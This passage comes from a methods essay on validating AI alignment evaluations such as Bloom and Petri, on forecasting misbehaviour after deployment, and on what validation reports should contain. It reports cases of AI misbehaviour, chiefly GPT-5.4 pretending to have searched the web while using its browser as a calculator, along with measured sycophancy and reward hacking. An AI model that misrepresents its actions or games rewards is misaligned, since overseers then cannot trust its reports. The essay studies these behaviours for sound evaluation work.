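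A proper test of the ranking would need an independent measure of the same behaviours in the same 16 models. The closest thing to this is a comparison with an evaluation in Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5, in which Bloom reproduced the order of four Claude models. A random order would match one time in 24. But the researchers had given Bloom examples that mirrored the system card's method, so the match is better evidence that Bloom can replicate an existing evaluation than that either evaluation is right. The 0.86 figure is for transcripts, so it doesn't test the ranking of models. By Viola's bound, even a correlation of 0.9 across 16 models and several behaviours would not guarantee anything about choosing a model separately for each behaviour.

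An outsider can work all this out because Gupta and colleagues reported the correlations of the weak judges as well as the strong ones, the quirk that failed, the advantage their prompts gave to Claude, and the configuration files. Many validation papers give only the best correlation. Gupta and colleagues also tell users to cite every Bloom result with its configuration.

### Later tests of Petri

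Petri and Bloom both have one model question another and a third judge the transcript, but Petri explores many behaviours at once, while Bloom measures one. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested Petri 2.0 by comparing ordinary Qwen models with versions whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. Petri's overall score for concerning behaviour separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.99. Most of the variation in scores came from differences between the models under test, and the scores stabilised within ten reruns.

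This is another model-organism test, with a better contrast because the altered models were not following a description that the auditor shared. It has the same limit, since the AUROC compares reruns of models at three sizes and so rests on three pairs of models, however many reruns there are. Gautam and colleagues say that passing such a test does not show that scores reflect safety in real use. They also found that when a very strong model asked the questions in their own tool, SimpleAudit, even safe models scored badly and the differences between them collapsed. The auditor that finds the most failures may therefore rank models poorly.

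Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, varied what the auditor was given to read before it started. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 5.7 out of 10 for sycophancy and Grok 4.5 averaged 3.4. When the auditor could draw on a real codebase, DeepSeek averaged 4.1 and Grok 5.0. Each average comes from 20 audits, so the second gap could be due to chance, but the change in the gap is more than three times its standard error. On reward hacking, giving the auditor transcripts from a related benchmark raised Grok's score from 1.7 to 6.1, and the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase.

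The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which score was closest to the truth. Its three judges agreed moderately well about behaviour, with coefficients of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement about the scenarios' realism was at most 0.15. Slater and colleagues attribute this to nearly all the scenarios getting similar realism ratings. An agreement coefficient depends on the spread of the sample, just as a validity coefficient does.

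### Testing predictions about deployment

None of these studies compares a score with what a model did after release. Petrova and Burden list this as future work and suggest correlating their scores with incident reports and user complaints. Such data would need careful interpretation, because popular models get more complaints simply by having more users. Capability could also explain a correlation, because Petrova and Burden's general alignment score correlated at 0.72 with a capability index across 19 models.

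Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that such predictions cannot rest on the model alone, because what users encounter also depends on the surrounding prompts, tools and oversight. In their experiment, instructions to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for giving that help from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, while GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33. The study is small, with 180 transcripts spread over three models and four sets of instructions. But if the effect of a product's instructions varies this much between models, a ranking of bare models could change once companies build products around them. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want every alignment claim to name the level at which its evidence was collected: the model, single responses, whole interactions or deployment.

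The most direct test so far is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast of the new model's rate of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4 they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and they registered their hypotheses in advance.

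Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The 60 data points come from 20 categories, and some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so copying the previous model's rates would probably have produced a high correlation too. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than copying those rates.

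The method did better on categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, getting the direction right 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual test prompts, real prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content such as sexual material. On those categories the new method was right 92 percent of the time and the usual prompts 54 percent. Leaving out the categories that changed little raises the new method's percentages, but the comparison between the two methods is fair. In the largest miss, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the real one. Since the same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, the test can't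 detect misbehaviour that the graders always miss.

A similar test of Bloom would start with elicitation rates for a set of models, recorded before release with fixed settings. After release, researchers would measure the same behaviours in a random sample of real conversations, and people would check some of the grades. Researchers would then compare the two sets of rates across models, separately for each behaviour and type of product, and test whether the elicitation rates predict better than a forecast of no change. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with reasonable power takes about 29 independent models, so several developers would have to take part. For rare behaviours, distinguishing 10 from 20 cases per 100,000 conversations takes about 235,000 conversations with each model. Developers could reduce that number by oversampling suspicious conversations and weighting them back to their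 true share.

If Bloom's forecasts failed, the cause could be either the invented tasks or the simulated environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by running real tasks, taken from the institute's own use of a coding assistant, in the evaluation's simulated environment.

### What to report

Viola proposes a *validation card* with three items. The first is the full table of scores and real outcomes, with the number of trials behind each outcome and the regret of each decision. The second is a fallback: researchers who cannot publish the table should give the mean maximum rank violation, the number of candidates, whether the metric ever ties for first place, and each candidate's average score and average real result. The third is the decision the validation is meant to support, with the tasks and candidates it covers.

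The fallback also includes the *worst rank violation*, which is the largest real gap in each task between two candidates that the metric fails to order correctly, averaged over tasks. In a given task, this gap is the most that anyone could lose by using the metric to choose from any subset of the candidates.

Viola's card covers decisions. A claim that an alignment metric is predictive also needs the checks on sampling and search, which makes nine items:

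1. The population and the decision: which models or transcripts people will use the metric on, and what they will choose with it.
2. The rule for choosing the sample. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) states that its 100 test completions comprised 33 with low scores, 34 with middling ones and 33 with high ones. Anyone who knows how common each band is in use can reweight such a sample.
3. The standard deviations of metric and outcome, in the sample and in the population.
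4. The number of independent units, separately from the number of transcripts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran 1,500 Petri audits per condition but warns that they fall into 15 clusters, and limits its claims accordingly. If audits in the same cluster had a correlation of only 0.05, the 1,500 would be worth about 250.
5. Every metric, judge, prompt and threshold tried. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) shows the change in all 22 of Petri's misbehaviour scores for four models. A reader can work out that four or five of those 88 intervals would exclude zero by chance.
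6. A confidence interval that resamples the independent units.
7. Simple baselines, such as capability, the previous model's rate or the average for each task. Viola recalls John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884, which were 96.6 percent correct when forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2 percent correct.
8. Results by band, including the cases near any threshold and the range in which people will use the metric.
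9. The raw table, or Viola's fallback.

### A badly stated claim and a well-stated one

Suppose the invented laboratory has warning scores for 200 checkpoints, follows up the 20 highest and the 20 lowest, and writes:

> Our warning score strongly predicts misbehaviour (r = 0.72, p < 0.001) and can guide release decisions.

The numbers are correct, but a reader cannot tell that the middle 160 checkpoints are missing or how many scores the laboratory tried. The p-value only rules out the absence of any relation, which was hardly the question. If the laboratory follows up all 200, it can write this instead:

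> We want to use the warning score to choose which of our checkpoints to release, usually from about ten. We drew 200 checkpoints at random, eight from each of 25 training runs. The standard deviation was 10 points for warning scores and 2 percentage points for misbehaviour rates, about the same as in all our checkpoints. The correlation between score and misbehaviour rate was 0.50 (95 percent interval 0.32 to 0.65, from resampling whole runs). We had tried 12 versions of the score on older checkpoints and settled on one before this test. Training computation alone had a correlation of 0.30 with misbehaviour, and the score and training computation together had a correlation of 0.52. Among the 50 checkpoints with the lowest scores, the ones we would consider releasing, the correlation between score and misbehaviour was 0.27, and misbehaviour rose by 0.1 percentage points per point of score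 (standard error 0.05). When we picked the lowest-scoring of ten random checkpoints, its misbehaviour rate was on average 1.5 percentage points above that of the best of the ten, against 3.1 for a random pick. The attached table lists every checkpoint's run, score, number of tasks and number of violations. All the tasks were simulated, and we have not tested whether the score predicts behaviour with real users.
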